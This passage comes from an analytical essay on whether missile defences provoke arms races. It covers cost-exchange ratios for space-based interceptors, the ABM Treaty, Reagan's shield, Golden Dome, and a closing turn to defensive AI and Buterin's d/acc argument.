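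If a government that defends its cities also responds to its rival's build-up, the two can keep building with no natural limit. If one government will accept no more than ten arriving warheads and the other insists on being able to land at least 20, no pair of arsenals satisfies both. Each keeps buying enough to offset the other's last purchase, as in the runaway case of Richardson's equations, until one can no longer afford it.

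### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator who advised President Reagan on arms control, made the marginal cost ratio a test of American policy. Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles, in 1983. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Nitze said that any new defence would have to survive a direct attack. It would also have to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning cheap enough to expand that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to respond with more offensive weapons. Later writers usually add a third requirement, that the defence should work.

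Nitze thought that a defence too expensive to pass his test would encourage more missiles and countermeasures, when the aim was to move both countries from offence to defence. The model supports this warning, but it also suggests that a low price alone may not be enough to prevent a buildup. The interceptor's price, k, does not appear in the rival's condition, so for any given number of interceptors, the rival adds the same number of warheads whatever each interceptor costs. A low price discourages the rival only if the rival looks ahead and expects the defender to cancel each new warhead cheaply. Even then, a state guarding a minimum deterrent may keep building, because otherwise it would have no deterrent.

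Survivability also affects cost, since a rival can attack the defence instead of trying to get past it. Brilliant Pebbles, a late-1980s plan to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, grew out of Reagan's programme. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that estimated small ground-launched anti-satellite weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Pebbles. The weapons that China and Russia have since tested are probably much more expensive than the ones in that study. But a rival could also use up the interceptors in orbit by launching cheap rockets with engines that look like a real missile's, since each interceptor can be fired only once.

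### How many interceptors one missile requires

Defending with interceptors in orbit is especially expensive because most of them are too far away to reach a missile in time when it takes off. Stein and colleagues' method shows how large the problem is. If a missile's engines burn for 100 seconds and the defence needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 70 seconds to reach the missile before its engines stop. At 4 kilometres per second, it can cover 280 kilometres in that time.

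Only interceptors inside a circle of that radius, which covers about 246,000 square kilometres, can reach the missile in time. Orbits that pass as far north as North Korea cover a band of about 347 million square kilometres. The band is about 1,400 times the area of the circle, so about 1,400 interceptors must be in orbit for every one within reach. Four missiles launched together from one base would require 5,646 interceptors.

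The number needed falls with the square of the distance an interceptor can cover, so small changes in time change it greatly. This is largely why published estimates differ so much. The table's three estimates from Stein and colleagues all assume the 4-kilometre-per-second interceptor and 30-second delay.

| Estimate | Attack launched at about the same time | Interceptors in orbit | Interceptors per missile | Cost per missile |
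|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and Grego, 2025 | 4 liquid-fuel missiles from North Korea | At least 1,600 | 400 | Not given |
| Lamb and Grego, 2025 | 10 solid-fuel missiles from North Korea | 40,000 | 4,000 | $100 billion to build and launch |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | 10 intercontinental missiles | 7,800 | 780 | About $74 billion over 20 years |
| Stein and colleagues | 4 North Korean missiles with a 100-second burn | 5,646 | 1,412 | $6.1 billion to build and launch |
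| Stein and colleagues | 110 Chinese missiles with a 190-second burn | 27,319 | 248 | $1.1 billion to build and launch |
| Stein and colleagues | 34 heavy Russian missiles | 2,646 | 78 | $335 million to build and launch |

Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) mentions ratios as high as 1,600 interceptors for every missile, but Lamb and Laura Grego's figure of 1,600 is for four missiles. Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-chaired the American Physical Society study with Lamb. For ten solid-fuel missiles launched from anywhere, not just North Korea, Lamb raises the number to about 60,000 interceptors.

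The Congressional Budget Office estimates that an interceptor satellite would cost $22 million on average. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, each would last about five years, so the United States would need nearly 1,600 replacements a year. Stein and colleagues think the office assumed that the system would release interceptors 15 seconds after a launch. That would leave almost no time for a person to decide, and the system might shoot down a peaceful space rocket.

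Stein and colleagues deliberately assume a low cost of $1.3 million per interceptor before launch, which they think the programme is unlikely to achieve. Their Russian estimate is low also because it counts any interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most of the warheads may already have separated.

These estimates assume that one interceptor is within reach of each missile and that none miss. Sending two at each missile would double the size of the constellation.

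In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026), Lamb and Grego acknowledge that some experts want protection only against smaller attacks. Their examples on War on the Rocks include a limited Russian or Chinese strike with a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads, and an unauthorised launch of 16 missiles from one Russian submarine. At Lamb's ratio of 6,000 interceptors per missile, defending against even the dozen missiles would require 72,000 interceptors, a network about seven times the size of Starlink, the largest existing satellite network.

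A rival can also increase the number of interceptors a defence needs without building more missiles. The American physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile could finish its burn in 100 seconds with only a 5 per cent increase in weight. If China did this with the 110 missiles in the table, the defence would need about 130,000 interceptors instead of 27,319, according to the method used by Stein and colleagues. At their prices, the initial cost would rise from about $118 billion to $560 billion.

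### What supporters say

*Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s. The most important improvement is cheaper launch. SpaceX charges about $4,200 to put a kilogram into low orbit on its Falcon 9 rocket, and reports from 2024 put the company's own cost as low as $857.

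Lamb's figures, including his ratio of about 1,000 to 1, imply that a missile costs about $100 million. At that price, the 248 interceptors for each Chinese missile in the table cost about 11 times as much as the missile. They would cost about 5 times as much if the government paid only SpaceX's own launch cost, and about 3 times as much if launch were free. To break even, each interceptor would have to cost no more than about $400,000, including launch, and never miss.

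Supporters have claimed before that orbiting interceptors pass Nitze's test. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller called Brilliant Pebbles cost-effective at the margin against the Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile with ten warheads. They allowed about 600 seconds from launch until the last warhead separated. Stein and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines stop after about 250 seconds, and think an interception more than 100 seconds after that would achieve little. That leaves 350 seconds instead of 600, which roughly triples the number of interceptors needed if the defence takes 30 seconds to respond. Under Canavan and Teller's estimate, an interception could also count as a success after nine of the ten warheads had separated.

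The programme's leader, General Michael Guetlein, replies instead that the Congressional Budget Office "is not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. He may be right, but nobody outside the programme can check, because the design is largely secret. Guetlein told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that space-based interceptors might be too costly, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that the interceptors are no longer an essential part of the programme and that their inclusion depends on industry offering an affordable price. Affordability is an easier test to meet than Nitze's, because a rich country can afford a defence that its rival can offset for much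 less money.

Supporters have a better case for interceptors on ships or the ground, which can be kept near what they protect, so the defence doesn't need thousands of them in orbit. The SM-3 Block IIA, the ship-launched interceptor that hit an intercontinental-type target in 2020, will cost about $30 million in fiscal year 2027. If it succeeded 55 per cent of the time, stopping one warhead would cost about $55 million, which is less than the price of a $100 million missile with a single warhead. But if the missile carries five warheads, each costs the rival about $20 million, and the defender spends nearly three times as much to stop it. Nine perfect decoys per warhead would increase the defender's cost tenfold. The marginal cost ratio for such interceptors therefore depends mainly on whether the defence can recognise decoys.

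Countermeasures can also reduce how much a rival's missiles carry. An early study for Reagan's programme reportedly found that designers could cut a missile's burn to 60 seconds, but that this would reduce its payload by up to 20 per cent. Giving each warhead its own small rocket, so that one hit cannot destroy them all, adds weight. A defence could therefore reduce the number of warheads that arrive even if it never hit one, provided that the rival didn't build extra missiles to compensate.

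### Conventional missiles and drones

Defences against conventional missiles have recently had the same cost problem in war. The Missile Matters newsletter article *Running Twice as Fast to Stand Still* estimates that a modern interceptor costs several times as much as the ballistic missile it is meant to stop. Defenders often need to fire two or more interceptors at each missile, which pushes their cost disadvantage towards 10 to 1 or worse, not counting radars, launchers and command systems.

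The same article reports that in the Middle East the United States has fired an estimated two-thirds of its PAC-3 interceptors, which its Patriot batteries use against ballistic missiles. Factories still produce interceptors only in the low to middle double digits per month. Homeland Security News Wire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran's Missiles. China's Will Be a Far Greater Challenge* cites an American intelligence assessment that Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles after months of American and Israeli attacks.

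The interceptors can still be worth buying. The Atlantic Council argues that without missile defences, hundreds or thousands more people would have died in Israel, in the Gulf states and on American ships. A $4 million interceptor that saves a $100 million power station is good value even if the missile cost only $400,000. But the rival, which doesn't pay for the power station, decides how many more missiles to build by comparing their cost with what they can achieve. When an interceptor costs 10 times as much as a missile, the rival can expect to exhaust the defender's stock.

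*Running Twice as Fast to Stand Still* suggests that Western governments could either rely more on the threat of counterstrikes and keep interceptors for the most important sites, or develop much cheaper interceptors for mass production. Slow attack drones are a promising target for cheap interceptors because a small drone can catch them. As an example with made-up prices, if a $5,000 interceptor drone stops a $30,000 attack drone half the time, the defender spends an average of $10,000 for each attack drone stopped, a third of that drone's price. The attacker can respond with faster drones, but those cost more.

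### When both sides spend more

A cost ratio measured today may not hold once both sides have invested more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment. Their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software suggest that such increases favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

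A simplified version of the invasion case shows why. Suppose a border is 100 kilometres long and each defending unit can close one kilometre. The attacker has as many units as the defender and spreads them evenly, without knowing where the gaps are. With ten units on each side, nine attacking units get through. With 50, 25 get through, with 90, only nine do, and with 100, none do. In the software case, defenders who search thoroughly enough can find and repair nearly all the flaws that attackers might use.

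Missile defence does not reach such a turning point by growing in step with the attack. In the earlier example of 400 warheads against 44 ground-based interceptors, about 390 warheads got through. If both numbers double, about 779 get through. Every additional warhead needs another interceptor, whereas a border that is already closed stays closed when another attacker arrives.

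## What missile defence did to rivals' arsenals, 1967 to 2026

If cost were the only factor, a country facing a missile shield would probably respond by adding warheads. The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China have each had decades to respond to a rival's defences, and analysts still disagree about whether those defences caused the build-ups in their arsenals.

In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that defences which prevent an attack do not cause arms races. In June he met President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, where Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, explained to him over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was "bemused", according to a photograph caption from the National Security Archive (2021).

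### McNamara's speech and missiles with several warheads

The Soviet Union was then installing nuclear-armed interceptors, called anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), around Moscow. American intelligence analysts also worried that the "Tallinn system", a chain of new missile sites, might be a second, much larger ABM network.

In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara said that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers (*Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara, 1967). The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If all the alert weapons were launched, a Soviet defence would have had to stop more than 80 per cent of them to keep the damage below that level.

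McNamara applied the same reasoning to an American shield. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* quotes him as saying that if the United States built a heavy one, the Soviet Union would want to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage". He then announced a light ABM system anyway, to protect the country against China. According to Time, the Johnson administration had come under strong pressure to match the Soviet system and chose a middle course between a heavy shield and none.

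*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* had earlier listed five possible purposes for an ABM system: protecting cities against a Chinese attack, protecting Minuteman silos, stopping an accidental launch, discouraging blackmail with one or a few missiles, and protecting cities against a heavy Soviet attack. McNamara thought the last of these self-defeating. Time's *The ABM* reports his 1967 estimates that a $12.2 billion system might cut American deaths in an all-out war from as many as 120 million to 40 million, and that a $21.7 billion system might cut them to 30 million. These estimates assumed that the Soviet Union would do nothing in response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought saving some lives justified the cost, according to the State Department's official history.

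The clearest reaction to missile defence in the 1960s was the American response to Soviet defences. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) describes how Pentagon planners prepared for a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defence better than even the highest intelligence estimates. In 1968 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told the Senate that the United States had acquired multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) to stay ahead of whatever the Soviet Union might do. MIRVs let one missile send each of its warheads to a different target, so the defence has to stop several warheads instead of one. The first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service in 1970, and Poseidon submarine missiles, with about ten each, followed in 1971.

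Sankaran also cites two former Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who reported that by the late 1960s the US arsenal could destroy half of the Soviet population and 80 per cent of Soviet industry. The Pentagon had decided that destroying 20 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry would be enough for deterrence.

American planners had overestimated Soviet defences. US intelligence eventually judged that the Tallinn system was weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation, and the Moscow system had only 64 interceptors in the 1970s. McNamara said at the time that the evidence made little difference, because planners had to assume that a limited defence could become a very capable one. Much later, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, he conceded that the assumption of a nationwide Soviet system had perhaps been incorrect.

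But MIRVs were also useful for reasons unrelated to Soviet defences. Adding a warhead to an existing missile is a cheap way to hit another target, and the US Air Force had many targets to cover, including Soviet silos. The United States kept installing MIRVs after the worry about Tallinn had faded. Fear of Soviet defences probably made the programme start sooner and helped persuade Congress to fund it, but it cannot explain all the warheads that followed.

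### Telling a reaction from a build-up that was coming anyway

Sankaran supports the action-reaction reading, as do Lamb and Grego in War on the Rocks. On this reading, a defence leads rivals to add weapons or invent new ones, so governments that want to avoid a race should limit their defences. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that American programmes did not start the Soviet build-up, which continued despite American restraint.

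Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". In 1969, Richard Foster, an analyst at the Stanford Research Institute, estimated that the Soviet Union was spending $16–18 billion a year on strategic forces and increasing the amount. The United States was spending $8–9 billion a year and cutting it.

Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that each country took the other's weapons into account. They reject the claim that the United States led the race, and the belief that its rivals would have shown restraint if it had shown restraint. Several former officials they interviewed were blunter, and one said there was "not one piece of evidence" for the claim. But many of these officials had helped run or defend American nuclear policy, so they were hardly neutral.

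Both sides could be partly right. In Richardson's equations, a country arms partly in response to its rival's weapons and partly because of standing grievances. If Soviet leaders had strong motives of their own, their arsenal would have kept growing while the United States held back, which is what Brown observed. It could still have grown faster, or in a different direction, whenever the United States built a defence. Soviet growth during American restraint therefore does not show that defences were harmless.

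Timing helps somewhat to separate the two explanations, but missiles take years to develop, and a government may start work on the rumour of a defence. Knowing what the rival was already building is more useful, since a project older than the defence cannot have started as a response to it. Public statements of motive are weak evidence. John Foster was defending his programme when he blamed Soviet defences, and Russian leaders who blame American defences want to stop them. Archives are usually better, because officials arguing in secret about what to buy have less reason to disguise their motives. American archives on the 1960s are fairly open and some Soviet papers from the 1980s are available, but the relevant Chinese files are closed.

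The most useful study that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite was commissioned by the Pentagon in 1995 and drew on interviews with former Soviet officials. It concluded that the Soviet Union built so many weapons mainly because its arms industry needed steady production, but that the country did respond to American "qualitative technological advances". If so, American technology affected the kinds of weapons Soviet factories made much more than the number.

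| Year | American strategic warheads | Soviet or Russian strategic warheads | State of missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 4,500 | 1,000 | Moscow system under construction, light American system announced |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | Treaty limits both countries |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 | Only the Moscow system in service |
| 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 | Reagan's programme still in research |
| 2001 | 5,949 | 5,518 | United States gives notice that it will leave the treaty |
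| 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 | 44 American interceptors in silos |

The first three rows give Pentagon estimates, and the later figures follow the counting rules of two different treaties, so only large changes between rows are meaningful. In the last row, for example, each bomber counts as one warhead, whatever it carries.

### The 1972 treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they agreed to limit themselves to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose to defend silos in North Dakota, but closed that site in 1976, within months of completing it.

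A second agreement, signed the same day, froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads. By 1980 American strategic warheads had risen by about 60 per cent and Soviet ones by 140 per cent. This is the strongest evidence for the National Institute for Public Policy's case. If fear of missile defences had been the main reason to build warheads, the treaty limiting those defences should have slowed both countries' buildups.

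A supporter of the action-reaction reading could reply that MIRVs were already in production when the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s, probably in response to American missiles rather than to any defence. American fear of a Soviet missile defence could therefore have helped start a buildup that continued after the fear had gone. No one knows how many warheads the two countries would have built if both had also been expanding nationwide defences. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any later weapon can count as a delayed effect of an earlier defence.

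Britain is a better test, since its arsenal was small and many of its records are now open. British governments wanted to be certain that they could destroy Moscow, and they doubted that their Polaris missiles, with three warheads each, would get past the city's interceptors. They secretly spent about £1 billion on a project called Chevaline, which entered service in 1982 and replaced each missile's three warheads with two hardened ones and a set of decoys. Britain was not a party to the treaty, but it redesigned its deterrent in response to a defence that the treaty limited to 100 interceptors.

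### Reagan's shield and the offer to share it

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative cost about $30 billion over the next decade and put no interceptors into service.

Reagan also offered to share the shield with the Soviet Union. He raised the idea within days of the speech, repeated it in a televised debate in 1984, and put it to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summits in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. Sharing was meant to ensure that having the shield first gave no advantage, since neither country would need to catch up if both had it. Gorbachev did not believe the offer. He pointed out that the United States would not even sell his country oil equipment or dairy machinery, and said that sharing the shield would be a second American revolution.

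His doubts were reasonable even if Reagan was sincere. Reagan could not bind later presidents, and handing over a working shield would have taught Soviet engineers how to defeat it. Equal shields would still have favoured whichever country struck first.

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their ballistic missiles, and at times all their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the proposed American missile defence to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. Their dispute prevented a much larger cut than any treaty had achieved, even though the defence had not been built and many American physicists thought it never could be.

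The Soviet Union responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative mostly with research. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studied the papers of the Central Committee official Vitaly Katayev, found that in 1985 the leadership approved a large package of work on Soviet missile defences and on ways to defeat American ones, part of which continued projects from the 1970s. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched an 80-tonne prototype of a laser battle station, which failed to reach orbit. Work on that design had also begun before Reagan's speech.

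Soviet warhead numbers do not appear to have risen faster because of Reagan's shield. They grew by about 440 a year between 1972 and 1980 and about 430 a year between 1980 and 1990. Gorbachev's scientific advisers told him that countermeasures would be much cheaper than a matching shield. In 1987 he stopped demanding limits on the American programme as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which the two countries signed that December. In 1991 they signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited each to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules.

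Supporters of Reagan's missile defence programme say it forced Gorbachev to make concessions. It certainly made him want to negotiate, since stopping it was one of his main aims at Reykjavik. But the programme was also an obstacle for a time, because agreement became easier only after he stopped insisting on limits to it.

### The United States leaves the treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed a treaty to reduce each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. In 2010 New START lowered the limit to 1,550.

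Russia's deployed arsenal kept shrinking for years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, contrary to the simple prediction that missile defence causes rivals to build more. Soviet-era missiles were wearing out, and Russia could not afford to replace them all. The US withdrawal may still have changed which missiles Russia kept. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force. Russia's parliament had approved START II on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived.

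Trachtenberg and colleagues quote Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, who points out that the United States removed the extra warheads from its land-based missiles and Moscow did not follow. This is good evidence that one country's restraint does not automatically lead its rival to show restraint too. But the United States was also building missile defences then, so Russia was not responding to restraint alone.

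In March 2018 Putin announced several new weapons. War on the Rocks reports that he presented them as a direct response to the American withdrawal. The following weapons are the most relevant to missile defence.

- Sarmat is a heavy intercontinental missile that could approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the main American radars.
- Avangard is a glider that leaves its rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, below the height at which the interceptors in Alaska can hit a target.
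- Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly far enough to go round defences.
- Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids them by travelling underwater.

These weapons are designed to get past the American shield, which supports Putin's explanation. Ordinary missiles would have been a cheaper way to destroy undefended cities. But Soviet engineers worked on a glider similar to Avangard in the 1980s and flew test vehicles around 1990. Work on the technology therefore began long before 2002, as the National Institute for Public Policy's reading would predict. However, the earlier glider was also meant to get past a shield, the one Reagan planned.

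Sankaran argues that Russia designs such weapons because its planners have to consider what American defences could become. The 44 American interceptors could stop only a handful of Russian missiles, but the United States has spent more than $67 billion since 2001 on the ground-based system alone. A new radar for its warships is almost 100 times as sensitive as the one it replaces, and the navy could soon have up to 50 ships able to carry missile interceptors.

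Sankaran also quotes Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, as saying that American officials "ridiculed" Russian officials for worrying that the SM-3 interceptor might be able to hit intercontinental missiles. The worry turned out to be justified in 2020, when the US Navy used a later version of the SM-3 against such a target.

### China's expansion

In 2002 China had about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. As late as 2020 the Pentagon put China's total stockpile of warheads in the low 200s. Its estimate rose to more than 500 in 2023 and a little over 600 in 2024, and the Pentagon expects the stockpile to exceed 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 independent analysts found around 300 new Chinese missile silos in satellite pictures.

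The action-reaction reading does not easily explain the delay. The United States installed its first interceptors in 2004 and had 44 by 2017, but China's total hardly changed until about 2020. In the meantime, though, China added mobile missiles, which are harder to destroy, and put several warheads on some of its older missiles. In 2016 it also objected loudly to an American missile-defence battery in South Korea, whose radar it feared could observe Chinese launches.

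The size of China's increase does not show whether American defences caused it either. On the generous assumptions used earlier, 44 interceptors would stop about ten warheads. If China expected all its missiles to survive until launch, ten more warheads would compensate. But if it expected a first strike to destroy nine-tenths of its warheads, it would need about 100 more to have ten extra survivors. If the United States added 200 ship-based interceptors of the same quality, the defence would stop about 58 warheads, and China would need about 580 more. The actual increase of roughly 400 falls between 100 and 580. It could be a response to American defences combined with fear of a first strike, or to neither, since decoys would be a cheaper way to get past the interceptors.

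China has never explained the expansion in detail. It may want to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan, and it may think that a great power should have a larger arsenal. China's complaints about missile defence are probably sincere, but they do not show how many of the new warheads it would have built anyway.

### Golden Dome

In a January 2025 order, President Trump called for defences against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Even his first administration's 2019 missile defence review had instead relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. In the new order, Trump also asked for ways to destroy missiles before launch, which gives rivals another reason to worry about a first strike.

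General Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates it will cost $185 billion over about ten years. Edwards (2026) reports in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* that the estimate rose by $10 billion in March to pay for faster work on space systems. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Spread evenly, the two estimates come to $18.5 billion and $60 billion a year, so the longer period explains only part of the gap. The office also priced a system that would carry out the whole order. The Pentagon refused the office's request for briefings on the actual design.

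On 17 September 2026 Guetlein described a narrower first stage. By 2028 the programme is to connect mostly existing weapons and sensors to defend against a rogue state or a "coercive decapitation" attack, a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* calls the stages Epic 1 and Epic 2.

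The first stage resembles the more modest purposes in McNamara's memorandum. Protecting the leaders who would order retaliation could make deterrence more stable, much as protecting silos does, and the ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend its capital. If Guetlein's programme stopped at this stage, Russia and China would have less to fear from it. But the January 2025 order remains in force, and the first stage's radars, communications and command system would also serve the second.

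The most contentious part, interceptors in orbit, is at an early stage. In August Guetlein announced that the 12 contractors had passed ground tests of tasks such as sending sensor data to an interceptor and firing its engines. The next tests, flights to a set point in space, are due to begin in 2027. Each team that passes will receive $126 million, and the first to pass will get another $40 million. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* says a final test against a missile in flight should follow in 2029, with purchases possible from 2030.

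The command system is further along. Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's deputy, said in November that it had "passed with flying colors" in several tests (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026), but the Pentagon has released few details that would let outsiders check her claim.

The programme's funding is less certain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in a 2025 budget law, including $5.6 billion for orbital interceptors. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion, all but $398 million of it through another special bill that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that such a bill was unlikely, and Republicans lost control of Congress in November's elections. A Senate draft would instead add $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget, leaving the programme with little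 more than half of its request. The senators also want an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Holmes says she is not concerned, but Guetlein warned in August that the funding dispute put the programme at risk.

### What supporters say about the risk of a race

Supporters describe Golden Dome as a response to weapons that already exist. *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*, published by the American conservative advocacy group AMAC, argues that rivals' arsenals have outgrown a defence meant for rogue states. It also points to recent wars in which drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles arrived from several directions at once. To defend against such attacks, sensors and weapons that different services bought separately must work together. In one recent exercise, the US Army sent radar data roughly 9,000 miles by satellite,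 and the data was accurate enough for aiming weapons.

The historical argument for Golden Dome is that the United States kept its shield small and got little in return. Russia still developed new ways to get around it, and China roughly tripled its stockpile. Sankaran would answer that American restraint was never very convincing, because the United States promised a limited defence while developing parts of a larger one. Both arguments have merit. Russia and China would probably have modernised anyway, so cancelling Golden Dome would not return their arsenals to what they were. But a much larger shield could still change their plans.

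### New START ends

New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits American or Russian strategic warheads. Moscow had offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump did not respond, according to AsiaOne's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US, but fail to clinch big gas deal*, and some American politicians argued that an extension would have stopped the United States from answering China's build-up. War on the Rocks warns that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its existing missiles.

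Russia and China have jointly objected to American missile defence since at least 2019. In a joint statement on 20 May 2026, they called Golden Dome "an obvious threat to strategic stability", as The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* (2026) reports. They objected to its unlimited scope and its plan to destroy missiles before launch, and they called American policy on New START irresponsible. But Russia also supported China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks, which American critics gave as one reason for letting New START lapse.

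The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and agreed on a joint declaration. They reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms-control talks. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same pledge about nuclear war 41 years earlier. In 1985, however, their governments were already negotiating about missiles, and two major treaties followed.

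### Numbers, types of weapon and arms control

Missile defence has had a weaker effect on the size of rivals' arsenals than McNamara predicted. Strategic arsenals grew for most of the period when the ABM Treaty restricted defences, then shrank after the United States left it. The end of the Cold War explains most of the fall, so the fall doesn't show that defences reduce arsenals. The overall pattern suggests that political hostility, money and the demands of arms industries usually matter more than a rival's interceptors. The best evidence that defences enlarge arsenals is still the American MIRV programme, which the United States pursued partly in response to a nationwide Soviet missile defence that was never built.

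The evidence that missile defence changed the types of weapon rivals developed is much stronger. Britain's Chevaline programme replaced warheads with decoys, and the Soviet Union and Russia worked on gliders that could get past interceptors. Some of these projects had other motives or earlier origins, but Chevaline would have made little sense without Moscow's missile defence system. The third premise therefore fails for at least some rivals, because they had to build something new to stay as secure as before, even if they did not build more weapons.

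The effect on arms control has depended on whether rivals expected the defence to grow. Russia signed New START when the United States already had 30 interceptors in silos, so a small defence did not prevent deep cuts. Both countries recognised the link between offensive and defensive weapons in the treaty's preamble, and Russia said it might withdraw if American defences expanded too far. Reagan's shield blocked agreement at Reykjavik before it had any interceptors, because it had no upper limit. Golden Dome has the same problem, since rivals have no reason to treat its 2028 stage as final.

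If Russia now adds warheads to its missiles, the cause will again be hard to identify, because Trump's missile defence order and the end of New START came about a year apart and either could explain the increase. The treaty's inspections and data exchanges have also ended, so outsiders will find it harder to tell when the increase began.

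## Whether defensive AI in cybersecurity and biology gives rivals a reason to race

Reagan offered to share his missile shield with the Soviet Union so that having it first would give no advantage that Moscow had to match. The fourth premise of the argument for protective technology is that being first gives no such advantage. Supporters of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, want companies and governments to move as fast as they can to build AI that repairs software and speeds up vaccine development. If a country gains by getting such AI before its rivals, trying to be safe could start the kind of race that protection is supposed to avoid.

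### The case for defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues that good defences give people fewer reasons to coerce each other. A government has less reason to punish people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly, and less reason to chase hackers across borders if computers are hard to break into. He is much less keen on weapons, even those held by a country he supports. He writes that enthusiasm for military technology seems to require believing that the strongest power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

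He wants tools that protect whoever uses them, and he likes their makers to publish the designs. Balvi, a fund whose work he describes, has paid for air filters, cheap virus tests and vaccine research on condition that the results are open source. A foreign government that fears falling behind in air filters can copy the design. Being first is worth very little when designs are open, so the fourth premise is close to true.

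Buterin's case against slowing technology down fits the premise less well. He argues that restraint is unstable in a world without total control, because whoever cheats the most will get ahead. He allows some exceptions, such as the success so far of nuclear nonproliferation, but doesn't expect them to last forever. Governments that think this way about technology in general will probably think the same about a rival's defensive technology, at least when it has other uses.

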